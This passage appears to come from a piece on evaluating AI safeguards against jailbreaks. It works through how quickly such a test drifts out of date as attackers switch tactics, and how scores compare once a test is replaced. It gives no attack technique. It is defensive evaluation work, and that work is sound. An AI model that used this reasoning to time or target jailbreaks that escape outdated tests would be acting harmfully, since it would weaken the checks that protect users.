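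How often a test needs renewing depends on how quickly people change tactics. In the earlier example, new tactics succeed 18 percentage points more often than the old one. If people switch another 5% of attempts to the new tactics each month, the test's error grows by 0.9 points a month. A test renewed every three months would be off by at most 2.7 points, and one renewed every year could be off by 10.8. The objection therefore holds for tactics that spread gradually and in public, but not for a jailbreak kept within a closed group or one that reaches thousands of people in a week.

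Updating a test also makes scores harder to compare over time. If 3% of attempts succeeded on last year's test and 6% succeed on this year's, the safeguards may have got worse or the new test may be harder. A company can find out by running both tests on the same model whenever it replaces the old one.
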